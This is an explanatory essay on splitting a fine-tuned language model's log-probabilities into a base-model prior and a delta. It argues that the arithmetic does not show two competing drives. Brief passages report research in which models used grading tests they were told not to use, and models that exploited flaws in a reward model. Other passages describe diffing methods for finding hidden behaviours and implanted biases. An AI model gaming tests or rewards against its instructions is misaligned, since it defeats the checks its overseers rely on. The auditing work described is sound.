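# Does splitting a language model's output into a prior and a delta show two drives?

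## What does it mean to split a model's output into a prior and a delta?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the surrounding software picks one. Developers usually train the model first to predict a huge amount of existing text, and then to answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests. Anyone who has the versions from before and after this second stage can run both on the same text and write the logarithms of the later version's probabilities as those of the earlier version plus a correction. The earlier version supplies the prior, and the correction is the delta.

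Engineers use this split to steer and inspect models. It also invites a psychological reading, in which the prior is a drive to go on writing as in the first stage of training, the delta is a drive to do whatever the second stage rewarded, and the two compete over each word. A drive, or motive, is roughly a state that disposes a system toward an outcome of its own across varied circumstances, though people dispute what qualifies. The arithmetic of the split is simple and undisputed, but the psychological reading is open to dispute.

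### From text to probabilities

A language model works with small pieces of text called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given the text so far (the context), the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. How far it lies above or below the other logits in the same context matters, but its value alone means little.

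A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, where softmax yields 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

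Suppose a user has asked for something dubious and the reply can only begin with "Sure", "Sorry" or "Well", with logits of 2.79, 2.10 and 1.00. The exponentials of these logits are about 16.3, 8.2 and 2.7, which add up to 27.2. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies each exponential and the total by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

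Most of the work on the split uses log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.6 has a log-probability of about −0.51, and one with probability 0.1 has a log-probability of about −2.30, so less likely tokens have more negative values. Logs are convenient because they turn products into sums, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. A token's log-probability is also its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in that context.

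### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and training improves its predictions of what comes next (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic). A model that has had only this training is a base model.

Fine-tuning is any training after pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three main methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses judgments about which of several answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a reward for correct answers on tasks whose answers can be checked. Instruction fine-tuning, usually the first step, keeps the same kind of objective as pretraining.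 *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes it as the same next-token prediction on different text.

The change in behaviour is still large. Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling deadline and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training (the industry's name for the whole second stage), names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

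### The delta

Call the base model's distribution over next tokens p and the fine-tuned model's distribution q. For each token in each context,

delta = log q − log p,

and therefore

log q = log p + delta.

Suppose fine-tuning has made the model more likely to refuse the dubious request. The base model has the earlier probabilities, and the fine-tuned model has 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Next token | p (base) | q (fine-tuned) | log p | log q | delta |
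|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.51 | −1.61 | −1.10 |
| "Sorry" | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.20 | −0.36 | +0.85 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 0 |

Fine-tuning divided the probability of "Sure" by 3, multiplied the probability of "Sorry" by 7/3 and left "Well" unchanged. The delta consists of the logarithms of those multipliers. For a longer reply, the deltas of its tokens add up to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities of producing the entire reply. This is true whichever training method produced q, including methods that reward only finished answers.

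The distribution used as p is called the reference distribution. It usually comes from the base model, but it can also come from a model that has already had some fine-tuning.

Some papers, including *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), subtract logits instead of log-probabilities. This doesn't change how tokens rank within one context, but a single logit difference can mislead a reader. If the fine-tuned model's logits for the three tokens are 2.69, 3.95 and 2.00, the logit differences are −0.10, +1.85 and +1.00, and "Well" seems to have gained although its probability has not changed. Subtracting 1.00 from all three differences gives the delta in the table.

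A token can also have a large delta and still be unlikely. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its delta is about +6.9, eight times that of "Sorry", but the model will still almost never produce it. The delta measures change from a starting point, so it doesn't show what the model would write without the prior.

### What the split is for

The delta from one pair of models can be added to the output of another model. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) subtract the logits of a small untuned model from those of its tuned version, then add the difference to the logits of a large untuned model at each token. This shifts the large model's output in the direction of tuning without changing its parameters. The software runs all three models and actually computes the sum. A system that combines several models' logits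 in this way to choose each token is an ensemble.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives much the same procedure from reinforcement learning theory and is the source of the phrase "behavior delta". The paper treats the base log-probabilities as holding the knowledge from pretraining and the delta as holding what fine-tuning added. Its example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model puts its probability on places, but not reliably on the right one. The large base model has the facts but does not keep to the question. Adding the delta between the small fine-tuned and small base models to the large model's log-probabilities gives the right place.

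Other engineers adjust the strength of the delta. They multiply it by a scaling factor, λ, before adding it to log p, and apply softmax to the result. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model's output, setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model's, and a larger λ exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. In the example, raising λ from 1 to 2 takes "Sorry" from 0.7 to about 0.91 and "Sure" from 0.2 to about 0.04. "Well" drops to about 0.06 despite its delta of zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

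Exaggerating the delta is useful for auditing a model, or finding out what a round of training changed, including unintended changes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports that, in one case, a modest exaggeration raised the rate of harmful replies from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. One method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences.

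Kocher and colleagues read the differences without changing the output. They run both models over ordinary web text, note the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count which tokens turn up most often. The text need not concern the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained on documents about baking cakes may raise the logit of "cake" almost anywhere. In models with deliberately implanted biases, a single pass turned up tokens related to about a third of the biases. In another test, they sorted the raised tokens into clusters for a model trained on false claims about cake baking and about comments in Python code. One cluster held baking words in English and Chinese, another held mostly programming words, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which they trace to the headings of the synthetic training documents.

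The delta contains every difference between the two models. Here that included the third cluster, a typographical habit that nobody had set out to teach, so "rewarded" can be a misleading description of what is in the delta.

Most of this literature describes the split in modest terms. Mitchell and colleagues write of knowledge, skills and behaviour. Liu and colleagues call the model whose logits they add an "expert" and the one whose logits they subtract an "anti-expert". Kocher and colleagues write of finetuning "objectives", but they recover a list of tokens that points to the subject of the training. None of these descriptions requires the fine-tuned model to contain a motive for each term of the sum.

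### From two parts to two drives

Some writers do describe a conflict. The strongest version comes from Anima Labs, a research institute that j⧉nus and Antra Tessera founded in 2025. In an unsigned essay, it writes that today's models are "full of conflict between their base and agentic minds", where the base mind is the predictive engine that pretraining produced. The essay includes no measurements to support this claim.

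Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, make a more limited claim and do have data. They gave five models hard programming tasks, sometimes with the tests that would grade the code and sometimes with the tests plus an order not to use them. First-attempt success rates were 15.5% to 24.4% without the tests and 37.2% to 54.7% with them, including in the runs that prohibited their use. They attribute this to a conflict between a pretraining objective, to exploit every available signal, and an alignment objective, to obey the user. But they varied only the prompt, so the results are equally consistent with a model that has one disposition and follows this kind of instruction badly.

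A third group uses the language of forces. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare training to springs in series and find that fine-tuned models tend to move back toward their pretrained behaviour when trained further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this comparison and refers to the "pull" of the pretrained distribution. This pull concerns how further training changes a model's parameters, not a contest between two tendencies each time a finished model picks a token.

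So none of these writers gets the conflict from the split. An argument that did would have to go something like this:

1. At every token, the fine-tuned model's log-probability is the sum of two parts, one from the base model and one from fine-tuning.
2. The two parts often favour different tokens.
3. So the fine-tuned model has two motives, one to continue text and one to do what fine-tuning rewarded, and they compete.

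The conclusion in line 3 is the two-drive reading. Line 1 is trivially true, because the same subtraction works for any two models with a shared vocabulary, even if neither is derived from the other.

Line 2 is true of the example, where log p is highest for "Sure" and the delta is highest for "Sorry". How often such a disagreement affects the text has to be measured. In the experiments of *Logit Grafting*, adding a small model's delta to a larger model changed only 4–13% of the generated tokens, mostly at points where several continuations were already plausible. "Favour" also has two meanings in line 2. The prior favours a token that is likely, while the delta favours a token that has become more likely than it was.

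The doubtful step is from line 2 to line 3. In proxy-tuning, software adds together the outputs of separate models, but a fine-tuned model running alone computes q directly, and the delta appears only when a researcher also runs the base model and subtracts. Something inside the fine-tuned model might still correspond to the two terms. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), for instance, looks for the contribution of fine-tuning in the model's internal states, using a different decomposition from the one above. But finding such a correspondence would be a discovery about the network, since line 1 is true whether or not one exists.

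The first supposed motive, a desire to continue text, may not exist. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from. At one end, the underlying model is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. At the other, the model is more like a simulation engine that predicts probable text and has no aims, and all the agency belongs to the assistant character it simulates. They leave the question unsettled. On the simulation view, the prior describes which text is probable, so there is no desire to continue text for the delta to compete with.

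Liu and colleagues point out that their formula, which adds a small tuned model to a large untuned model and subtracts a small untuned model, can be grouped in two ways. It can be read as a large base model plus the effect of tuning, or as a small tuned model plus the effect of greater size, and every output probability stays the same. If two terms that favour different tokens were enough to establish two motives, regrouping the terms would give the same system a different pair of motives.

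## Why can any two models be related this way?

The delta is defined as log q − log p, so log p + delta is log p + (log q − log p), which equals log q. This proof uses nothing about language, neural networks or training. In the same way, anyone can write 9 as 4 + 5, even if they didn't use 4 to get 9.

The step requires p to be nonzero for every token to which q gives a positive probability, because zero has no logarithm and no multiplier can make it positive. Softmax always meets this condition, since e raised to any power is positive. The condition can fail when software trims the distribution. Many systems keep only the most likely tokens, up to some total share of the probability, and set the rest to zero, so a token may have a positive probability under q but zero under p. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a comparison of base and fine-tuned models by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, therefore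 uses a measure of difference that still works when one trimmed list lacks a token from the other.

### Two unrelated models

Suppose one laboratory trains a model from scratch on weather reports, and another trains one from scratch on poems. Both models receive the words "The evening sky is", and only three continuations are possible.

| Next token | p (weather) | q (poetry) | q ÷ p | delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
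| "cloudy" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| "clear" | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.96 |
| "weeping" | 0.01 | 0.70 | 70 | +4.25 |

The delta turns the weather model's distribution into exactly the poetry model's, although neither laboratory has seen the other's work. Using the poetry model as the prior instead only reverses the delta's signs. If the split were enough to establish two drives, the poetry model would have a drive to report the weather and another opposing it. By the same reasoning, the weather model would have a drive to write verse and another opposing that.

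The two models need a common set of tokens, but software can supply one. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) convert models with different vocabularies into models that predict single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Their method lists the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Once both models predict bytes, the subtraction works as before.

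### Counting the free numbers

With a vocabulary of V tokens, q consists of V probabilities that add up to 1 in each context. The last probability follows from the others, so q has V − 1 free numbers. The delta also has V entries and one constraint, because multiplying each token's p by e to the power of its delta must give probabilities that add up to 1. For a given p, the delta therefore has V − 1 free numbers in each context too.

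So the split doesn't compress q, because someone who has p still needs as many numbers to write down the delta as to write down q directly.

The split also predicts nothing, because every possible q has a delta that fits, so no measurement could refute the split. A stronger claim would be that the same delta leads from the base model to the fine-tuned model in every context. One context with a different delta would refute that claim. It would also require only a single set of 31,999 numbers, instead of a new set for each context.

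### Every model is the best policy for some reward

A result from reinforcement learning looks stronger. In that field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model, and its actions are replies to a prompt. Developers often train a policy to achieve a high value of average reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference distribution. Let m be the policy's distribution over whole replies and p the reference distribution. The penalty is a positive number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of m from p, which is the average of log m − log p over replies drawn from m.

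Whatever the reference, as long as it gives every reply some probability, every policy is the best one under this penalty for some reward. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) include a short proof in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Take any policy q and set the reward for each reply to β(log q − log p). A competing policy m then has the total score

average of β(log q − log p) − average of β(log m − log p),

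with both averages taken over the replies that m writes. The log p terms cancel, leaving

−β × average of (log m − log q),

which is −β times the KL divergence of m from q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible score is therefore 0, and only q reaches it.

In the weather example, with β = 1 and one-word replies, the rewards are the deltas in the table. The poetry model has an average reward of 2.62 and a penalty of 2.62, for a score of 0. A model that always wrote "weeping" would have a reward of 4.25 and a penalty of 4.61, for a score of −0.36. The weather model would have no penalty but an average reward of −1.16. The poetry model is thus the best compromise between this reward and staying close to the weather model, although its training used neither rewards nor a penalty for departing from the weather model.

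The best-known form of the result comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). Their *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced a training method, DPO, that learns from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. It does this without first training a separate model to predict rewards. The method starts from a known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty,

q = p × exp(r/β) / Z,

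where r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β(log q − log p) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the reply. If an examiner adds ten points to every answer to question 3, the ranking of those answers stays the same. Similarly, equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between replies and have the same best policy. Rewards that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class.

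Their Theorem 1 is that each of these classes contains a reward of the form β(log q − log p) for some policy q, provided the reference is nowhere zero and β is positive. Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class gives this reward. They prove in an appendix that each class contains only one. If there were two, their policies' probabilities would differ, for each prompt, by a factor that is the same for every reply. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1.

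For a fixed reference and β, then, policies and classes of rewards correspond one to one. Rafailov and colleagues needed this result to show that their shortcut doesn't rule out any reward that could explain people's preferences. But it also means the theorem can't serve as evidence about a particular model, since even a model that writes almost nothing but commas is the best policy for some reward.

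The word "every" in the theorem needs a qualification. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that such a network can represent only some rewards in this form. So for some rewards, no setting of the parameters gives the best policy. But any existing network has output probabilities to put into the formula, so there is a reward for which it is the best policy.

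### What "implicit reward" means

β(log q − log p) is usually called the implicit reward, and with β = 1 it is the delta. The formula constructs this reward from the model's own behaviour, although the name can suggest that it reveals a goal hidden in the model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on models best known for generating images, defines an implicit reward in the same way "from any policy", provided that the reference can produce whatever the policy produces.

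A model is always optimal for its implicit reward. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so the implicit reward is zero for every reply. As training changes the model, the implicit reward changes with it, so the model stays optimal. Yamashita and colleagues caution that this doesn't show whether the model maximizes the reward its developers intended.

For example, in one experiment they trained a small policy to write programs that print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. They tested each program on the numbers from 1 to 60, of which only 33 is a multiple of both. One training method rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. After 153,600 sampled programs, its policies passed 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. These policies could still have scored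 higher on the reward used in training, even though each was already optimal for its own implicit reward.

The construction also works for training that involves no reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text, and training moves its probabilities toward those of a teacher model on that text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probabilities of a third model in the formula for this training. The formula then has the form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the third model is the reference and the reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference's. They point out that the third model can be any model, because it cancels out. The teacher need not have come from it through reinforcement learning, and the two can differ in size. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026)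 repeats the derivation for "any reference policy with full support", meaning any that gives every token some probability. The same training run can therefore be described with a different implicit reward for each choice of reference, and the student learns the same thing in every case.

Even with a fixed reference, many token-by-token rewards can have the same best policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that a language model is always optimal for some token-by-token reward, which they warn "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe the whole family of such rewards in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Adding a bonus that depends on the text so far doesn't change the best policy if the next step takes the bonus back. For example, a reward that adds 5 points for "Sorry" and deducts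 5 from whichever token follows has the same best policy as the original. The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to pick one of these rewards as its goal.

An implicit reward might still happen to match a goal, and researchers can test how well it does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then checked whether the implicit reward ranked agreement above disagreement. It always did with the original replies, but it did so only about 2% of the time with paraphrases, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A separate reward model, built from the same language models and trained on the same data, scored 100% on both. If the implicit reward had represented a goal of agreeing, rewording the replies should not have reversed its ranking.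 However, this training used only eight fixed replies, and in tests that moved to a new subject, such as from general chat to mathematics, implicit rewards did as well as separate reward models or better.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The trained model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the model never produced a correct route. According to their theory, this can happen because training can raise the probability of correct routes relative to the reference model while leaving it tiny. Someone who read the implicit reward as a description of the model's behavior would have expected the model to write correct routes.

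### From the equation to the stages of training

Mitchell and colleagues use this result to justify their method. They treat fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and note that this view applies to any fine-tuned model because any language model is the best policy for some reward. They can therefore rewrite the fine-tuned model as the base model plus an implicit reward. They conclude that this gives a "clear delineation" of what each stage of training contributed, with knowledge in the prior and fine-tuned capabilities in the delta.

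The equation doesn't show that a model has two drives. The algebra still holds if the weather model replaces the base model and the poetry model replaces the fine-tuned one. But the poetry model learned nothing from the weather model, so there aren't two contributions to tell apart.

Mitchell and colleagues were writing about models that started from the base model. That history supports the weaker claim that the delta records how fine-tuning changed the output, but it doesn't show that knowledge from pretraining stays out of the delta. Suppose a base model usually continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 and "Rome" 0.005. After fine-tuning on polite answers that never mention geography, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01. The deltas are +4.50 for "Paris" and +0.69 for "Rome", so the delta favours the right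 city by a factor of 45. The model can only have learned in pretraining that Paris is the capital, but much of the effect of that knowledge now appears in the delta.

Experiments are therefore needed to show how cleanly the two contributions separate. Mitchell and colleagues combined base models and deltas of different sizes, and their results support their claim better than the algebra does.

### Facts about a delta that could have been otherwise

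A delta between any two models is guaranteed to exist, but engineers can still learn a great deal from a particular delta because its size and pattern could have been different.

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They had the trained versions solve problems from a mathematics competition, then compared each version's predictions with the base model's at every token. There was almost no difference at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. But the few differences mattered, since putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text recovered the gains from training, and the reverse swap removed them.

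The algebra doesn't require so few changes. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee so few either, since a version of the same model trained on example answers differed from the base model at far more positions. A KL penalty isn't necessary, because the version with the 83% figure was trained without one. The sparsity is an empirical finding about this kind of training, but it isn't evidence for or against two drives. Two motives that rarely conflict would produce it, and so would a single disposition that training had altered in a few kinds of context.

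Some values of a delta carry little information even about training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the log-ratio between a trained teacher and its earlier version as a reward for a student model. The ratio is useful where training meaningfully changed the teacher. If the student starts producing text to which both versions assign very low probability, the ratio can be large but is mostly noise.

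Regularity also needs checking. An arbitrary distribution has V − 1 free numbers, but the distributions real models produce are much more constrained. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges a model's logits in a large table, with a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. The table has approximately low rank, which means that weighted sums of a modest number of rows closely approximate all the others. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) formally defines this property and describes it as a general feature of modern language models.

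That is a substantial finding, and it could have been false. But if two tables have low rank, so does their difference, because its rank is at most the sum of theirs. The difference between the weather model's table and the poetry model's would therefore have low rank too, if both models are built like other modern models. A researcher who found low rank in the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version might mistake it for a trace of fine-tuning.

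## Does the delta change when a different model is taken as the base?

A different reference gives a different delta, even though the fine-tuned model's distribution, q, stays the same. Replacing a reference p with another reference p′ adds log p − log p′ to each token's delta, and that amount depends only on the two references.

Suppose the model in the three-token example was fine-tuned in two stages. Training on example answers first produced a timid model that began with "Sorry" 80% of the time, and training on people's preferences then made it slightly less timid. The table compares the final model with the pretrained checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the timid checkpoint, and a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

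| Next token | q | Delta from pretrained (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Delta from timid (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Delta from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.2 | −1.10 | +0.69 | −0.51 |
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | +0.85 | −0.13 | +0.74 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |

The delta lowers the probability of "Sure" and raises that of "Sorry" when the pretrained checkpoint is the base, but does the reverse when the timid checkpoint is the base. If we interpreted the delta as a second drive, we would have to say that the same model has a drive to refuse in the first case and a drive to comply in the second.

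With the uniform reference, each delta is the model's own log-probability plus 1.10, the logarithm of 3. The prior gives every token the same probability, so the delta has to account for all of the model's behaviour, including the grammar and facts it learned in pretraining. On the two-drive reading, the model would then have only one drive.

A suitable reference can produce almost any delta. To construct one, we choose a number for each token, multiply each q by e to the power of minus that number, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The delta from this reference is the chosen numbers, each plus the same constant. For example, the reference (0.25, 0.74, 0.01) gives "Well" a delta of +2.30 and the other two tokens slightly negative ones. Nobody would use this reference, but nothing in the algebra rules it out.

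The same choice comes up in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to recover a reward from demonstrations of skilled behaviour. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much an expert values each action from how the expert's probabilities vary between actions, after correcting for a reference distribution. They suggest a simple reference, such as a uniform distribution or a bell curve. A bell curve centred on no movement makes large movements unlikely. If a robot arm makes large movements in the demonstrations, the method will therefore estimate a higher value for them than it would with a uniform reference, although the demonstrations are the same.

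### The references in use

Auditing studies usually compare a model with the version from just before the training under investigation, which need not be a base model. For example, Kocher and colleagues looked for 52 implanted biases in a model built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant.

In DPO, the reference is usually the model after supervised training on example answers, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Some developers run DPO in several rounds. The model from one round then typically becomes the reference for the next, so the training objective changes each time, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes. In *Pre-DPO* (2025), a first round of training produces the reference for another round. That reference serves as a guide to where training could lead instead of keeping the model near its starting point.

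Some methods subtract a smaller model instead of an earlier version of the same model. Others use the same model with a different prompt, or with no prompt, as the reference. Training can also use several references at once. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that computes the DPO loss against each reference and takes a weighted sum of the losses.

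Some methods have no explicit reference model. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of preference training in which a reply's reward is the model's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. This avoids running a second model, and it bases the reward on the same probabilities that the model uses to generate text.

But leaving out the reference is closely related to using a uniform one. The KL divergence of a model from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. A KL penalty with a uniform reference is therefore an entropy bonus. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) proves that preference training with log q alone as the reward is equivalent to reinforcement learning with such a bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan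 and Akgün, 2025) extends the argument to SimPO, although SimPO's length adjustment and one other term don't follow from the derivation.

### Scoring the same model against another reference

Researchers can keep a trained model fixed and change only what they subtract from it. Liu, Liu and Cohan did a version of this with pairs of replies that GPT-4 had scored for quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and measured how often it ranked the better reply first. With a standard strength of KL penalty, the implicit reward, which subtracts the supervised checkpoint's log-probabilities, ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly. The trained model's own log-probabilities, with nothing subtracted, ranked only 49.5% correctly, which is about chance. For a second model, Tulu 2 7B, the figures were 77.3% and 46.2%.

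For any pair of replies, the better reply's delta minus the worse reply's delta equals the model's margin (the log-probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one) minus the reference's margin. Suppose the reference's margin is −5 and the trained model's is −2. The delta then favours the better reply by 3, but the trained model is still more likely to write the worse one. A reader who took the delta as a motive would conclude that the model prefers good replies, but would conclude the opposite from the same pair if the reference were uniform.

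The two measures came closer together when Liu, Liu and Cohan weakened the KL penalty. At the weakest setting, the Mistral model's own log-probabilities ranked 70.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for the implicit reward. So the disagreement between references depends on how much training has changed the model.

*RewardBench* (2024), a test of how well models judge replies, includes a larger comparison of 14 models scored with and without a reference model. Most of the 14 are described as trained with DPO. Every model's average score fell without the reference, by 4.5 to 18 points. The losses were greatest on safety questions, where one model fell by 48.7 points. Yet three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat without the reference. Their documentation doesn't name the reference used in training, so the testers may have picked a poor one.

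*RewardBench* also tested a "wrong" reference, a similar model with a different base, and accuracy fell to about chance. In *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to small errors and to style, removing the reference lowered the accuracy of four DPO models by 6 to 14 points.

These results show that the choice of reference can greatly affect what a delta measures, but they don't show that a good reference is a component of the model. Without a reference or a correction for length, a long reply gets a low score because it has more tokens, each with a negative log-probability. Subtracting the reference removes much of this effect, along with the effects of rare words and difficult subjects. A sensible reference would therefore improve the scores whether or not the model contained anything like a second motive.

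The improvement is not universal either. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses log-ratios to grade the steps of an answer. When the grader was built from a strong model that already had preference training, dropping the reference reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

### Training with another reference

Changing the reference during training also changes the trained model. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained their two models with several references and measured how well the resulting models followed instructions. GPT-4 compared each answer with one written by GPT-4, and the scores are length-adjusted win rates in percent. Each entry is the best score across several KL penalty strengths.

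| Reference during training | Mistral model | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before DPO) | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| Own supervised checkpoint | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |
| Own supervised checkpoint, without the instruction | 13.63 | not tested |
| None | 12.84 | not tested |

In the fifth row, the reference is the probability the supervised model gives the reply without seeing the user's instruction, so the delta measures how much the instruction raises that probability. In the last row, training without a reference still improved the model, but its replies were about twice as long as those of the model trained with its own checkpoint as the reference.

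For both models, the best reference was a model they were not built from. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 comes from the same base model as the Mistral model in the experiment, and Llama 3 is a successor to Llama 2, from which Tulu 2 was built. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained. Their results fit this, but two models and two outside references are weak evidence for a general rule.

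An earlier experiment in *sDPO* (2024) also got better results with a reference other than the starting model. For two 7-billion-parameter starting models, a reference of similar size that had already been through preference training worked better than either the starting model itself or a much larger, more capable model. In reinforcement learning, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) consistently got better results on mathematics when the reference was the version of the model that wrote the latest batch of answers rather than the fixed supervised checkpoint.

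Dropping the reference seems safer when the training data are fixed. Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in online training, where the model keeps writing new summaries and a reward model scores them. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, models of all three sizes they tried soon began exploiting flaws in the reward model. The middle-sized one did so even at much lower learning rates and never beat its supervised starting point. The smallest became stable at a lower rate, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that fixed data and SimPO's extra terms partly replace the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that training becomes markedly less robust without a reference.

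Engineers therefore have good reasons to prefer one reference to another, namely stability, accuracy and cost. But if the best reference for training were also one of the model's motives, the Mistral model would have a motive that belongs to a different model.

### One sum, two priors

Even after someone has chosen which models to combine, the combination need not have a unique prior. The proxy-tuning formula of Liu and colleagues, for example, can be grouped in two ways:

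large base + (small tuned − small base) = small tuned + (large base − small base).

Suppose the models have these logits for the dubious request.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small base | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small tuned | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Combined | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first grouping, the prior is the large base model, which favours "Sure". The correction is (−1, +1, 0), which favours "Sorry" and represents the effect of tuning. In the second, the prior is the small tuned model, which favours "Sorry", and the correction is (+1, 0, 0), which favours "Sure" and represents the effect of size. The combined logits are (1, 2, 0) either way, so softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of about 0.67.

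The first grouping looks like a conflict between an urge to continue text and a trained habit of refusal. In the second, the trained habit is part of the prior, and the supposed opponent is whatever a large pretrained model has that a small one lacks. Both groupings give the same sum, so we can't use it to tell which description is right, even though the software here runs three separate models.

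The grouping also affects whether a result looks like a gain or a loss. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in Python to steer a 13-billion-parameter base model. On one set of programming problems, the base model scored 33.7, the small Python model 68.9 and the combination 65.7. The combination gained 32 points if we treat it as the large model with a correction for tuning, but lost about 3 if we treat it as the small Python model with a correction for size. Liu and colleagues used the second grouping to explain why the larger model hadn't helped, suggesting that more general pretraining may be of little use to a model that already specializes in code.

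### Who decides how many parts there are?

Nothing in the equation requires two parts. The final model in the opening example came from the timid checkpoint, which came from the pretrained one, so its log-probabilities are also the sum of three terms:

log q = log pretrained + (log timid − log pretrained) + (log q − log timid).

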